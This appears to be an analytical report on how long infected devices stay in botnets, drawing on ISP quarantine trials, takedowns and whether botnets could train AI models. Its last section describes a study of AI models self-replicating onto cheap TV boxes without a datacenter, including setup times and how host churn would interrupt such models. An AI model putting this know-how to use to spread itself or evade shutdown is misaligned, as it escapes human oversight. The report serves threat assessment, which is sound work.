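The 83 hosts were 0.02% of all the identifiers seen, but about 0.7% of the hosts present on an average day. Some of them may not have been infected devices, because researchers who monitor a peer-to-peer botnet often run machines that pose as hosts, reply to every request and never leave. The team considers nearly all the hosts it found to be real infections because the hosts were scanning for victims, but it couldn't identify the devices behind the 710.

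Shared identifiers are another possible source of error. Mozi calculates its identifier from the clock and two process numbers, and the researchers in 2022–23 found that devices of the same type often produced the same identifier after a reboot. They excluded identifiers active at two addresses at once. Without this check, several routers of one model could look like a single host that never left. However, a device that rebooted during the study would have changed its identifier and couldn't have been among the 83.

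Measuring download servers gives a very different lifetime for Mozi. Mohammed and colleagues report that the devices supplying malware lasted a median of 11 days and a mean of 8.68 days. They probably identified devices by internet address, since a download link contains one, and a device can keep its address through a reboot. The 11-day figure may therefore combine several sessions of one device, which brings it closer to the length of an infection spell. It is also higher because they excluded devices seen only once, which had the shortest stays.

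The team compared these with a second botnet that still had an active operator. Its hosts downloaded their malware from only seven servers, which lasted a median of 31 days and a mean of 29.71. With so few servers, the operator probably chose them for reliability and may have been renting them, so their lifetimes are weak evidence of how long an ordinary infected device stays in a botnet.

Devices that have been infected for a long time can also drop out of a botnet all at once. In October and November 2022, almost all of Hajime's Iranian hosts became unreachable at the same time, most likely because of internet restrictions during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini. On 7 December 2022, Mozi suddenly lost hosts at one provider, where it had up to 4,671 during the study. The 20 Hajime hosts on the same network remained. The researchers suspect that the provider had quarantined the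 infected customers or patched their routers.

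## Cleanup and reinfection in internet providers' records and trials

If a provider did quarantine its customers infected with Mozi in December 2022, it first had to identify them. Providers can do this because they log which address each customer had and when. With those logs, a researcher can follow one customer's infection through address changes, which isn't possible with sinkhole data alone. A provider can also warn some customers, leave others alone, and compare how long the two groups stay infected.

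Researchers at Delft University of Technology have worked with providers to do both. They measured how long infections lasted, so the lifetimes they report are longer than the sessions of a few hours seen in Hajime and Mozi.

### Which customers a provider hears about

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) found in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* that nearly 88% of the 96 million addresses from which Mirai contacted a network telescope between January 2016 and April 2018 belonged to consumer broadband providers. Only 0.2% belonged to hosting companies, which rent out servers. Consumer providers can therefore reach the owners of most of these devices.

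The provider in the study, a European company with several million customers, relied on the Shadowserver Foundation to detect infections. Shadowserver, a non-profit, sent it a daily list of infected addresses gathered from sinkholes and decoys. The network telescope picked up about 150 infected addresses a day on the provider's consumer network, and Shadowserver's list held only about a tenth as many. A provider can't warn customers it doesn't know are infected, so the results for unwarned customers are probably a better guide to most infected machines than the results for warned ones.

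### A randomised trial with Mirai customers

The provider's strongest measure was quarantine. It blocked access to all but 41 websites, including webmail, online banks and antivirus companies, and redirected the customer's browser to a page about the infection. Customers could end a quarantine themselves by filling in a form about the steps they had taken. After two quarantines within 30 days, they had to ask the provider's staff to end it. Anyone who did nothing got full access back after 30 days. Quarantine also cuts the malware off from its operator, so a training run would lose the machine as soon as quarantine began, even if the owner never removed the malware.

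In a trial from November 2017 to April 2018, Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to quarantine, an email with cleanup advice, or 14 days without notice. They compared them with 97 others whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017 using an older version of the message, for a total of 220. They also followed infections among the provider's business customers and at its cheaper subsidiary brand, neither of which received notices about this kind of malware.

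To decide whether a customer was clean after 14 days, the team watched for another 21 days and treated any new sighting as the original infection continuing. This changed the result for 34 customers. Some of them had probably cleaned the device and caught Mirai again, so the rule undercounts cleanups.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined, new message (trial) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
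| Quarantined, older message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Emailed (trial) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (trial) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| No notice, subsidiary brand | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| No notice, business customers | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantined customers got rid of Mirai significantly faster than customers who got no notice (p = 0.036), while email made no measurable difference. Only half of the emailed customers interviewed later remembered the message. The groups were small, though. After two weeks, about 3 of 40 quarantined customers were still infected, compared with about 11 of 43 who got no notice. The effect on speed is clearer, since 88% of the quarantined customers were clean after five days but only 60% of the others were.

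Few customers followed the advice in full. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a second randomised trial, with 177 Dutch customers who had Mirai-family malware. The notice listed five steps: find the connected devices, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router, and change the router's password. In a follow-up survey, 92% of the notified customers said they had taken at least one step, and 24% said all five. In *The Thing Doesn't Have a Name* (Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021), only 4 of 17 participants managed to complete every step.

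Taking all five steps raised the chance of cleanup by 32%, but receiving a notice had a larger effect than the number of steps taken. Many customers did something that wasn't on the list. In the earlier trial, about a third of the quarantined customers told the provider they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. About 40% had also disconnected a device, which does work.

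### Infections that end without a warning

Many customers in the first trial recovered without being notified, partly because Mirai sits only in working memory, so an owner can remove it unknowingly by unplugging an infected device such as a video recorder. In the group that received no notice, about 37% of the infections appeared only once or twice in the telescope data and were gone within an hour.

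The business customers fit this explanation. Their infections lasted a median of 198 hours, three times the median for consumers who received no notice, and 58% were clean after two weeks (the paper's text gives 55%). More of their infected devices were routers, security cameras and videoconferencing equipment, which a business is likely to leave running. Çetin and colleagues suggest that these devices were rebooted less often and so had fewer chances to lose the malware, but they had no reboot records to test this.

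The type of device may matter too. About half of the infected cameras and video recorders still had Mirai after 14 days, compared with about a fifth of the routers and storage boxes. But the team could identify only 36% of the devices, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

### Reinfection in the laboratory and at home

A reboot leaves the weak password in place, so the team tested how quickly seven vulnerable devices would be infected again. They infected each device with a copy of Mirai, rebooted it, and confirmed that the malware was no longer running. Then they reconnected it to the internet and waited to see when it would be reinfected. They did this three times for each device.

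Mirai reinfected six of the seven devices, each within an hour on average. The router took less than two minutes, the satellite receiver about five and a half, the printer 19, and the three storage boxes between 15 and 47. The camera was still clean after 48 hours because its login service refused all attempts for 30 minutes after a wrong password, and so many infected machines were guessing passwords that it stayed locked.

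By contrast, only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group showed signs of Mirai again in the five months after their initial tracking period.

Part of this gap comes from how the team counted, since it treated a quick reinfection after a reboot as part of the same spell. The five customers are those whose infection came back after the tracking period had ended. So rapid reinfection could have been common during a spell, which would also fit the evidence that most of Hajime's and Mozi's new identifiers belonged to returning devices. This doesn't explain why the spells ended at all, since a vulnerable device connected directly to the internet should never stay clean for three weeks.

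Customers who received a notice could have disappeared from the data because of their own actions. Of the 60 who told interviewers they had read their notice, 22 had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password and 23 had reset a device. Resetting certain routers also closes the openings through which outsiders can reach devices in the home. These actions don't explain why most customers who received no notice also disappeared from the data for at least 21 days.

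Some of those devices may have been exposed only briefly. Çetin and colleagues give the example of an owner who connects a storage box to a friend's network, where it catches Mirai, and then takes it home. The laboratory devices were exposed the whole time and kept their factory passwords, so they were easier to reinfect than a device that is usually behind a home router.

Another possibility is that different malware took over the devices. The telescope recognises Mirai by a quirk in its scanning, so it would miss malware without that quirk. The researchers think this unlikely, because Mirai was still active on the network and none of the customers reappeared in the other two sources, Shadowserver's list and a set of decoys. But the customers' absence from those sources is weak evidence, since each caught only about a tenth as many infected addresses as the telescope. The researchers regard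 the low reinfection rate as correct but unexplained.

The laboratory times suggest that a botnet loses an exposed device for an hour or less after a reboot, but the customer data suggest that most devices leave for good within two weeks, at least on this network.

### Computers in quarantine

The same provider quarantined customers for other malware too, most of it on Windows computers. *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) analysed all 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers between April and October 2017. It counted a customer as clean if the same infection didn't reappear within 30 days of release.

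After the first quarantine, 69% of customers were clean and stayed clean, 4% were clean but caught the same malware again more than 30 days later, and 27% were still infected. The 71% cleanup rate in the abstract covers only the 805 customers who released themselves from quarantine. Letting customers release themselves did little harm, since the rate was 75% among those who had to go through the provider's staff.

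More than 40% of the infections ended within a day of the first notice, and 7% remained after a month. All infections with Gozi, an older Windows malware program, ended within the month. Infections with two newer programs, Fobber and Rovnix, lasted longer, perhaps because the standard removal tools didn't yet deal with them.

A minority of customers account for much of the remaining infected time. Quarantine succeeded for only 53% of the 303 customers who went in a second time, and three customers went in seven times. The median gap between two quarantines was four days, so most of these repeats were infections that had never gone away.

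The measured rate of reinfection depends on how the researchers distinguish a new infection from an old one. With the 30-day rule, 13% of repeat quarantines counted as reinfections. A 20-day rule would have given 16% and a 40-day rule 7%. Under the 30-day rule, 51 of the 881 customers who cleaned up after their first quarantine (about 6%) caught the same malware again, which is close to the 5 in 97 for Mirai.

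The study had no comparison group, so the effect of quarantine can't be separated from cleanup that would have happened anyway. Forty-two customers ignored the notice and stayed in quarantine for the full 30 days, but 86% of them were clean afterwards. The researchers had no firm explanation, but suggested that automatic tools such as Microsoft's malware remover, which arrives with Windows updates, may have removed the infections.

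### Storage boxes that survive a reboot

Owners of storage boxes infected with QSnatch had no such tool. These boxes, made by the Taiwanese company QNAP, hold files for households and small firms and usually stay on day and night. QSnatch writes itself into the box's permanent storage and its list of scheduled tasks, so it starts again after a reboot. It also blocks updates to the box's software, which might remove it.

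Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, compared QSnatch with Mirai and with a group of about 20 Windows malware families, using a Dutch provider's records of 760 customers from May 2020 to May 2021. They measured each infection from the first to the last day that Shadowserver reported the customer, even if the customer's IP address changed. The table's figures are in days, except in the last column.

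| Malware | Customers | Mean | Median | Upper quartile | Longest | Still infected after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 425 | 36 | 0 | 26 | 359 | about 10% |
| Mirai | 107 | 19 | 1 | 24 | 182 | almost none |
| QSnatch | 228 | 108 | 76 | 181 | 365 | about 30% |

A median of 0 means that at least half of the Windows infections were seen on only one day. Mirai infections were nearly as brief. About half or more of each were gone within a week, while nearly 80% of the QSnatch infections remained.

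Windows malware also survives reboots, so persistence alone can't explain why QSnatch infections last so long. Antivirus software may find and delete Windows malware without the owner doing anything, and unplugging an infected device is enough to remove Mirai. An owner with QSnatch has to know about the infection and deliberately remove it. QNAP's instructions involved 84 separate actions, which the provider cut down to nine steps.

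Cleanup depended heavily on the provider's notice, as a fault in its procedures showed. While changing to a new system, the provider sent some customers their first email weeks or months late, more or less at random. Rodríguez and colleagues had full notice records for 51 of the QSnatch customers they interviewed. Of these, 24 were clean within two days of their first email, and nine of the 24 had by then been infected for 31 to 241 days. None of the interviewed customers had done anything about the infection before hearing from the provider.

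The remaining 27 needed reminders. Six of them received 11 to 18 emails and were infected for 128 to 273 days. One man had waited for a free Sunday, another was abroad, and a third had twice mistaken the email for a fraud. More than half of the people interviewed worked in IT, so lack of skill wasn't the obstacle for most of them. Less experienced owners might have taken longer.

These averages understate how long the hosts in an established botnet stay, because hosts that stay longer are more likely to be present at any given time (length-biased sampling). In a steady botnet, the mean stay of a host picked at random is the ordinary mean plus the variance divided by the mean. With the standard deviations that Rodríguez and colleagues report (76 days for Windows malware, 36 for Mirai and 110 for QSnatch), that is about 196, 87 and 220 days respectively. On average, half of that time would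 still remain. The typical new Windows infection, by contrast, was gone from the records after a day.

These infection times can include periods when the botnet couldn't use the machine. A home computer can be infected for 196 days and switched off for more than half of them, and a Mirai device may have rebooted many times, losing the malware each time until it was reinfected. Devices infected with QSnatch should come closest to being available throughout, because they are seldom switched off and keep the malware when they are.

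### Where the clock starts

Internet providers' records date an infection from the day Shadowserver first reports it. The machine may have been infected for months by then, so the recorded duration can be too short. It is also too short when the last report comes well before the real cleanup because the malware has gone quiet or the machine is switched off. *Let Me Out!* notes that even a machine with a lasting infection doesn't appear in the reports every day.

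The list also leaves out many short infections. A device that has Mirai for only an hour may never contact a sinkhole or a decoy, so the infections in a provider's records are probably longer than average. It is hard to tell which error is bigger. The share still infected after 180 days is more reliable than the medians, because an error of a few days at either end changes it little.

Notices also shorten the infections. All the QSnatch customers eventually received one, and an infection that nobody reports to the owner could last until the owner replaces the device. The Windows infections in the same records lasted longer than those in the earlier quarantine study. A quarter of them lasted 26 days or more, while only 7% of the quarantined customers were still infected after a month. Most of the later customers were emailed instead of quarantined, which probably explains part of the difference,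 but the malware and the years also differed.

### Providers that do less

Çetin's and Rodríguez's teams followed customers of European providers that look for infected customers and contact them, which many providers don't do. Quarantine costs money and annoys people. About 10% of the customers in the 2018 study complained about the disruption, and 3% threatened to cancel their contracts.

*Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) compared 342 broadband providers in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020. It used a network telescope to count the IP addresses infected with Mirai or a close relative each day. Subscriber numbers explained about half of the variation in infections, but some providers had about a thousand times as many infections as others of similar size.

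The researchers tested two possible reasons. One was that providers had closed the network ports through which Mirai spread, for instance by changing the default settings on customers' routers. More than three quarters of the providers had fewer of these ports open by the end of the study, but this had no significant effect on infections. Later versions of Mirai may have avoided the closed ports. The telescope data in the 2019 study show that by 2017 and 2018 the malware mostly attacked devices' web interfaces, whereas Noroozian's team measured remote login, file transfer and router management ports.

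General cleanup was also linked to fewer Mirai infections. Providers in the top quarter for reducing Windows and similar malware had 29% fewer Mirai infections than those in the bottom quarter. The gap was 48% when providers were ranked by how well they reduced other malware on connected devices. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that providers may do better to handle all reports of infected customers well than to take measures specific to Mirai.

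That conclusion is plausible, since the trials show that contacting customers can work, but the comparison is weaker evidence than a trial. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of a provider's actions from those of its customers' actions. A country where people often replace old equipment would have less of every kind of malware, whatever the providers did. The researchers' counts also don't show whether a well-run network has fewer new infections or shorter ones.

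Still, with differences this large, most hosts in a worldwide botnet are probably on networks with little cleanup. They may stay infected longer than the hosts in the European records, especially with malware like QSnatch, which persists until a warned owner removes it. Mirai infections could instead be shorter, because home routers in developing countries reboot much more often, and each reboot at least interrupts the infection.

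## What takedowns did to botnets

A takedown can cut an operator off from every infected host on the same day, whereas an internet provider that quarantines infected customers removes hosts one household at a time. Police, courts and companies seize or block the addresses that hosts contact for instructions, redirect the hosts to servers the operator doesn't control (sinkholing), or send a command that deletes the malware. Only the last method cleans the machines, but any of them would stop a training run that needed the operator's servers.

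### Seizing names and blocking servers

On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted QScan and QTRouter, two systems built by a Chinese hacking group called QTFY. The Hacker News (2026) lists NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among the group's targets. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable networks and devices. QTRouter passed the hackers' traffic through other machines, including hacked cameras and routers, to hide that it came from China. Both relied on domain names written into their code (Uren, 2026, *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*), so the government could disable them by seizing those names with a court's permission.

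Network companies can get a similar effect without a court order. Lumen, an American company that carries a large share of the world's internet traffic, "null-routes" the addresses of control servers, so its network discards anything sent to them. An infected machine can still reach those servers if its connection doesn't cross Lumen's network.

An operator may also have more than one way to reach the infected machines. Glassworm, a botnet of software developers' computers, had four, one of which used the titles of Google Calendar events. CrowdStrike, a security company, blocked all four at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026, according to its account *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026). The company told TechRadar that blocking only one would have let the operators rebuild quickly through the others.

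### Sinkholing a botnet that has no servers

Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that had infected Windows computers since 2003, lasted until 31 August 2026, when CrowdStrike and several countries' police forces sinkholed it. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes the takedown. Each host kept a list of other hosts that anyone on the internet could reach, checked every 40 minutes whether they still answered, and dropped those that stopped responding. Sality never checked whether a machine that answered correctly was really infected, so CrowdStrike could join the network, get the real hosts removed from the lists, and put its own sinkholes in their place. Most infected computers were behind firewalls, where CrowdStrike couldn't contact them directly, so it had to wait for them to contact one of its sinkholes and then emptied their lists.

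CrowdStrike announced the operation the next day and reported that all of the more than 15,000 infected machines were now contacting its sinkholes. The malware is still on those machines, and programs that Sality had already installed keep running, so owners have to remove them. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* adds that the Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to notify the owners.

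Earlier cases suggest that this will take a long time. CrowdStrike compares the method to the one defenders used against GameOver Zeus in 2014. The GameOver Zeus and Conficker botnets both shrank slowly once they had no operator.

### Deleting the malware remotely

The FBI went further with KV, a botnet of home and small-office routers and firewalls that Chinese state hackers used to hide the source of their attacks. *KV-botnet*, a follow-up report by Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, dates the first warrant to 6 December 2023. The team assumes the FBI soon began sending the hosts commands to remove the malware and protect the devices. In 2023, someone sent Mozi's hosts an update that had much the same effect.

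Legal authority can limit how many hosts a takedown reaches. In one action, the Justice Department neutralised only "the U.S. portion" of a network of routers that a Russian military intelligence unit had hijacked. A botnet spread over many countries would lose only some of its hosts that way.

### What a training run would lose

An infected machine that nobody controls still counts as infected in a provider's records or a sinkhole's log, but it can no longer contribute to a training run. If a run exchanged updates through the operator's servers as often as INTELLECT-1 did, seizing those servers would within an hour leave every host unable to exchange updates, however long the malware stayed on the machines.

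In a peer-to-peer botnet the loss would take longer, because each host has to lose its contacts separately. Judging by Sality, it might take about a day, though that figure relies on CrowdStrike's assessment of its own operation. A successful takedown leaves the operator no hosts to continue the work, whereas cleanup by owners leaves some, as among the unwarned customers in the quarantine trial.

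### How long operators kept control

The table gives the time from the earliest trace of each botnet to its takedown. The botnets may have started earlier, because researchers can date only the activity they find.

| Botnet | Main use | Earliest trace | Takedown | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV, including its JDY cluster | Hiding the source of espionage; scanning for targets | February 2022 | December 2023, announced January 2024 | 22 months |
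| Raptor Train | Espionage and scanning | May 2020 | September 2024 | 4 years 4 months |
| QTRouter | Hiding the source of espionage | November 2022 | August 2026 | 3 years 9 months |
| Sality | Installing other malware, lately to steal cryptocurrency | 2003 | August 2026 | 23 years |
| Kimwolf | Flooding websites with traffic | October 2025 | March 2026 | 5 months |

The QTRouter date is the least certain. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists the domain name that QTRouter devices used to log in as first seen in November 2022, but the group dates from 2018 and had used similar names before. KV's starting date is for JDY, a group of hosts that scanned the internet for targets. Black Lotus Labs first saw the more valuable relay hosts at work in July 2022.

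Operators usually kept control for a long time after someone had noticed them. Black Lotus Labs began the investigation that uncovered Raptor Train in mid-2023, over a year before the takedown. It also tracked QTFY's systems for a year before the government acted, or for more than 18 months according to what one of its researchers told The Hacker News. Researchers had known about Sality since 2003. Part of the delay in these cases was the time it took to understand the system and prepare a joint operation.

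Control of a botnet could lapse without a seizure. KV's operators stopped work in late May 2023, when Western governments and companies published reports on the hackers using it, and did not resume infecting large numbers of devices until August. A training run could presumably have continued through such a pause, but an operator who feared discovery might have stopped it too.

The servers behind a botnet also change over time. Raptor Train's operators rented most of their control and management servers, which lasted about 77 days on average. They had between one and five control servers from 2020 to 2022, and around 60 by mid-2024. The operators therefore kept control of the botnet while replacing its servers many times.

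### Seventeen days in Raptor Train

Raptor Train infected routers, cameras, video recorders and storage boxes. Black Lotus Labs found that a device stayed in the botnet for about 17 days on average. The botnet had more than 60,000 active devices at its peak in June 2023 and about 30,000 in August 2024.

To stay at 30,000 hosts with a mean stay of 17 days, a botnet needs about 1,800 new infections a day, or roughly 160,000 over a three-month run. The operators evidently managed this. Most of the malware couldn't survive a restart, which Black Lotus Labs takes as a sign that the operators weren't worried about losing devices, since there were always more to infect.

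Many of the arrivals were probably returning devices. At 1,800 a day, the 14 months after the peak would have brought in about 750,000 infections, but Black Lotus Labs reports "more than 200,000" devices for that period. The comparison is rough because the device count may be too low and the 17-day average may not hold for the whole period, but it fits the evidence from Hajime and Mozi, where the same devices kept coming back under new identifiers.

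Seventeen days is much longer than the sessions in those two botnets, even Mozi's, which averaged about two days. Part of the gap may arise because Black Lotus Labs watches traffic between devices and control servers, so a router that restarted and rejoined at the same address could look like one continuous stay. The 17 days are best read as falling between the length of a session and the length of an infection.

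### Numbers before and after

Takedown announcements usually give the total number of devices a botnet has infected over time. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* puts Raptor Train at more than 200,000 devices, nearly seven times the number active the month before. CyberScoop, a news site, reports that Sality infected more than 11 million devices over its lifetime, but only about 15,000 were left to cut off when it was taken down. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* reports that in March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the servers behind Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, four botnets that had together compromised more than three million devices. Lumen (2026) saw 2.9 million addresses in Aisuru alone during 2025, but about 31,500 on an average day.

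The daily counts are the right comparison for a count after the takedown. Daily or monthly counts are available for KV from both before and after its takedown.

KV's relay cluster had around 100 hosts in a typical month. When they began to disappear, the operators noticed almost at once and tried to rebuild. From 8 to 11 December 2023 they contacted 3,045 devices, about thirty times the cluster's usual size. These included 2,158 Netgear ProSAFE firewalls, a third of all those on the internet. Black Lotus Labs found that 630 of the devices were in contact with the operators' server on more than one day, and calls this a reinfection rate of 20.69%. Contact on more than one day doesn't prove that a device was reinfected, so the true rate could be lower.

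The operators' attempt to recover failed. Lumen blocked their replacement servers in early January 2024, and Black Lotus Labs saw no new ones that month. More than two years later, the lab still described the relay cluster as largely defunct.

JDY fell from about 1,500 hosts in December 2023 to about 650 in mid-January 2024, although the FBI was probably not targeting it. Its control servers went quiet for about 15 days, and Black Lotus Labs thinks the operators had turned all their attention to saving the relay cluster. Lumen's blocking of JDY's servers on 13 December may also explain some of the fall. A training run on these machines would have stalled for about two weeks and lost over half its hosts because of an operation against another part of the botnet.

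By June 2026 JDY was back above 1,500 devices. Black Lotus Labs says it has more than doubled since the takedown, which is correct if measured from its lowest point, but the botnet had only returned to its December 2023 size. Paganini (2026), in *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks*, notes that the devices had also changed. The old JDY ran almost entirely on two models of Cisco router, while the new one includes equipment from at least half a dozen other manufacturers. The operators had replaced the lost machines with different ones, which would not have held any part of a computation running in 2023.

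The two counts are 29 months apart, so JDY may have recovered within weeks or taken two years. Growth in other botnets shows that weeks are possible when an operator has an effective way to infect devices. The trade magazine Pipeline reports that Lumen saw Kimwolf triple its hosts in a week. Mirai grew even faster in its first day. The KV botnet did not grow that quickly, perhaps because its operators depended on a few old device models and on servers that Lumen kept finding.

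Some operators build a new network after a takedown. Police took down Emotet, a botnet of Windows computers, in January 2021, and criminals later rebuilt it. In January 2024 the Justice Department neutralised a network of hundreds of routers controlled by Russia's military intelligence service, and the later action against hijacked routers involved a unit of the same service. In other cases rivals take over the devices. After a security firm disclosed the flaw that Kimwolf used to spread, several botnets copied its method and competed for the same machines, according to Krebs on Security.

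It is too early to measure any recovery for Sality, Glassworm or QTRouter. According to CyberScoop, CrowdStrike considers the Sality operation irreversible because the malware spreads by attaching itself to program files, so a corrected version would have to compete with the old one for the same files. That makes the old network hard to repair, but the operator could still build another botnet with different malware.

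### Botnets that nobody has found

All of these cases come from botnets that somebody found and decided to take down. Botnets that nobody has found, or that defenders have found and left alone, have no end date, so the table can't include them. This biases the periods of control in the table downwards.

The bias could be large for relay networks, because their operators try to stay unnoticed. KV's operators kept the relay cluster small and opened their servers to new infections for only about an hour at a time. QTFY bought access to a commercial service that people in China use to get around internet censorship, to mix its traffic with that of thousands of ordinary customers. Uren thinks KV was caught relatively quickly, after nearly two years.

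Lumen monitors about 46,000 control servers a day and disrupted about 5,000 in all of 2025. Other companies and police forces also disrupt servers, and many of the servers Lumen monitors may be short-lived anyway, so the two figures don't give a survival rate. But they suggest that most operators never face a takedown of the kind described here.

A botnet that trained a model would probably be easier to notice than a relay network. On INTELLECT-1's schedule, each host would send and receive updates for about 7 minutes in every 45, day and night, and its processor would run at full load the rest of the time. Black Lotus Labs advises defenders to look for large data transfers leaving a network, which such a host would produce. Kimwolf, the noisiest botnet in the table, lasted only five months, but its attacks reached 30 terabits per second and its victims complained to the police. A training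 run wouldn't knock anyone else offline, and the owner of a slow computer may not complain. It is therefore hard to say where a training botnet's lifespan would fall between Kimwolf's five months and Raptor Train's four years.

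## Infected machines with processors that can train

Researchers have measured how long infected machines stay in botnets mostly for routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices. These are usually left on, which makes them useful for hiding traffic or flooding websites, but they have little memory and slow processors. Machines that could do a useful share of a training run are a smaller group, and the same studies contain much less data on how long attackers keep them.

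### Memory and speed

Training a model takes far more memory than running a finished one. To run a model, a machine has to store its parameters, but it can round them to 4-bit numbers with a modest loss of quality. A model with 10 billion parameters then takes about 5 gigabytes (GB). Training changes the parameters in many tiny steps, and rounding to 4 bits would erase those changes. The most common training method, Adam, also stores three numbers for each parameter: the adjustment calculated from the latest batch and two running averages of earlier ones. At 32 bits each, the parameter and these three numbers take 16 bytes, so the same model needs 160 GB, plus room for intermediate results. Developers can reduce this, but doing so usually makes training slower or less accurate.

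The table applies the figure of 16 bytes per parameter to several machines. The memory sizes for routers, cameras and storage boxes are typical values.

| Machine | Memory | Largest model it could train alone | Machines needed to hold a 10-billion-parameter model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home router or camera | up to about 0.5 GB | 30 million parameters | 320 or more |
| Home storage box | 1 to 8 GB | 60 to 500 million | 20 to 160 |
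| Android TV box, better-equipped model | 4 GB | 250 million | 40 |
| Gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card | 24 GB on the card | 1.5 billion | 7 |
| Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU | 80 GB | 5 billion | 2 |

These counts are too high for the small devices, because they assume all the memory is free, and a router needs most of its memory for its own software. The gaming PC could just about hold a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's largest model in 2019.

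The gap in speed is even wider. On paper, an RTX 4090 does about a third as many calculations per second as an H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training. The RTX 4090 was the fastest consumer card of its generation, and most home computers have nothing nearly as fast. Many home routers have processors without any circuits for fractional numbers, so they do that arithmetic in software. If one infected computer in 100 had an RTX 4090, an operator who wanted 1,000 of the cards would need a botnet of 100,000 computers.

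### One AI model on fifteen TV boxes

Android TV boxes, which people plug into a television to stream video, are among the most powerful devices that botnets have infected by the million. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman tested whether such devices could run AI models. They were concerned about malware that carries its own AI model from machine to machine and would be hard to shut down because it has no central server.

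Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, over 15 off-brand boxes that each cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or roughly 25,000 words a day. Anthropic estimates that two million boxes, about as many devices as the Kimwolf botnet had at its peak, could run 133,000 copies of the model and would match about 40 H100 GPUs, or one H100 for every 50,000 boxes.

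The real number of boxes per H100 could be higher, because the 15 boxes shared a local network and home internet connections would slow them down. It could be lower if each box worked alone, because a box that holds one slice of a model probably spends much of its time waiting for the others. But a box working alone could train only a very small model. Two million may also be too many to expect online at once, since only about 1% of the addresses that Lumen saw in Aisuru, a related botnet, were active on an average day.

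The experiment measured how fast the boxes could run a model, and they would be slower at training one. Training takes about three times as much calculation per token, because each box also has to work backwards through the model to find how each parameter affected the error. The boxes would then have to exchange their updates.

Splitting a model over many hosts also makes training easier to interrupt. If each host stayed in the botnet for 17 days on average, as devices did in Raptor Train, and was equally likely to leave at any moment, a group of 15 would lose its first host after about 27 hours on average. With Mozi's mean session of about two days, the first loss would come after little more than three hours. Training would stop each time until another host took over the missing part of the model. Hosts already present in an established botnet tend to stay longer than new ones, so an operator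 who chose hosts carefully would lose them less often.

An AI agent would take longer to set up the model than many hosts stay in a botnet. Anthropic estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an agent running on the boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on a new device with Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma. Half of Mozi's sessions in 2025 ended within about 10 hours. Ordinary malware needs only seconds, so an operator could save most of the setup time by sending a ready-made program to every device of a known type. An AI agent, however, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware that Anthropic tried, which included Macs, servers and a PC with an RTX 4090.

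Anthropic hasn't shown that a model small enough to run on the boxes can spread by itself. In a separate test, the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2 copied a much smaller model onto all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials, and onto seven in the other. The researchers had left the devices open to it, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was too large for the devices. No other freely downloadable model they tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate. But a more capable small model would still run slowly on these boxes.

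### Claims that botnets already do AI work

Security researchers' descriptions of the 7777 botnet make it very unlikely that it was training AI models, although the news site WebProNews reported in June 2026 that it was, citing the technology news site The Register. *Quad7 Activity* (2025), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, describes a botnet made up mainly of home and small-office routers, first from TP-Link and later also from Asus. Hacking groups linked to China used it to guess passwords. The entry, which MITRE updated at the end of July 2026, lists no AI work.

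Guessing passwords takes very little computing power. The operators wanted the routers for their internet addresses, because login attempts from thousands of ordinary homes are hard to block. Team Cymru's *Botnet 7777* cites early reports of about 10,000 hosts, some of which made only two or three login attempts a week. Even if every router were as fast as one of Anthropic's TV boxes, which is a generous assumption, 10,000 of them would do about a fifth of the work of one H100.

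A more serious claim comes from an advertisement on a criminal forum, which Morag (2026) analysed for the security company Flare in *Mycelium Framework*. The seller describes malware that sorts infected machines by their processors, graphics cards, installed AI models and stolen passwords, and gives each one suitable work. A machine with a language model might draft large numbers of scam messages, while one with only an ordinary processor would do simpler jobs. Morag calls it the first botnet he has seen offered as an AI service.

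The seller provided no code and no proof that the system exists, and Flare found no other trace of it. Morag thinks parts of the advertisement are exaggerated but considers the design feasible because criminals already use nearly all of its components separately.

Even if the offer is real, it is for running models, not training them. The best-quality tasks would go through stolen accounts with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so those companies' data centres would do the computing instead of the infected machines. The seller also advertises automatic retries when a machine fails. Retries work well for a scam message, which another machine can write from scratch, but a training run would also need a recent copy of the lost machine's work.

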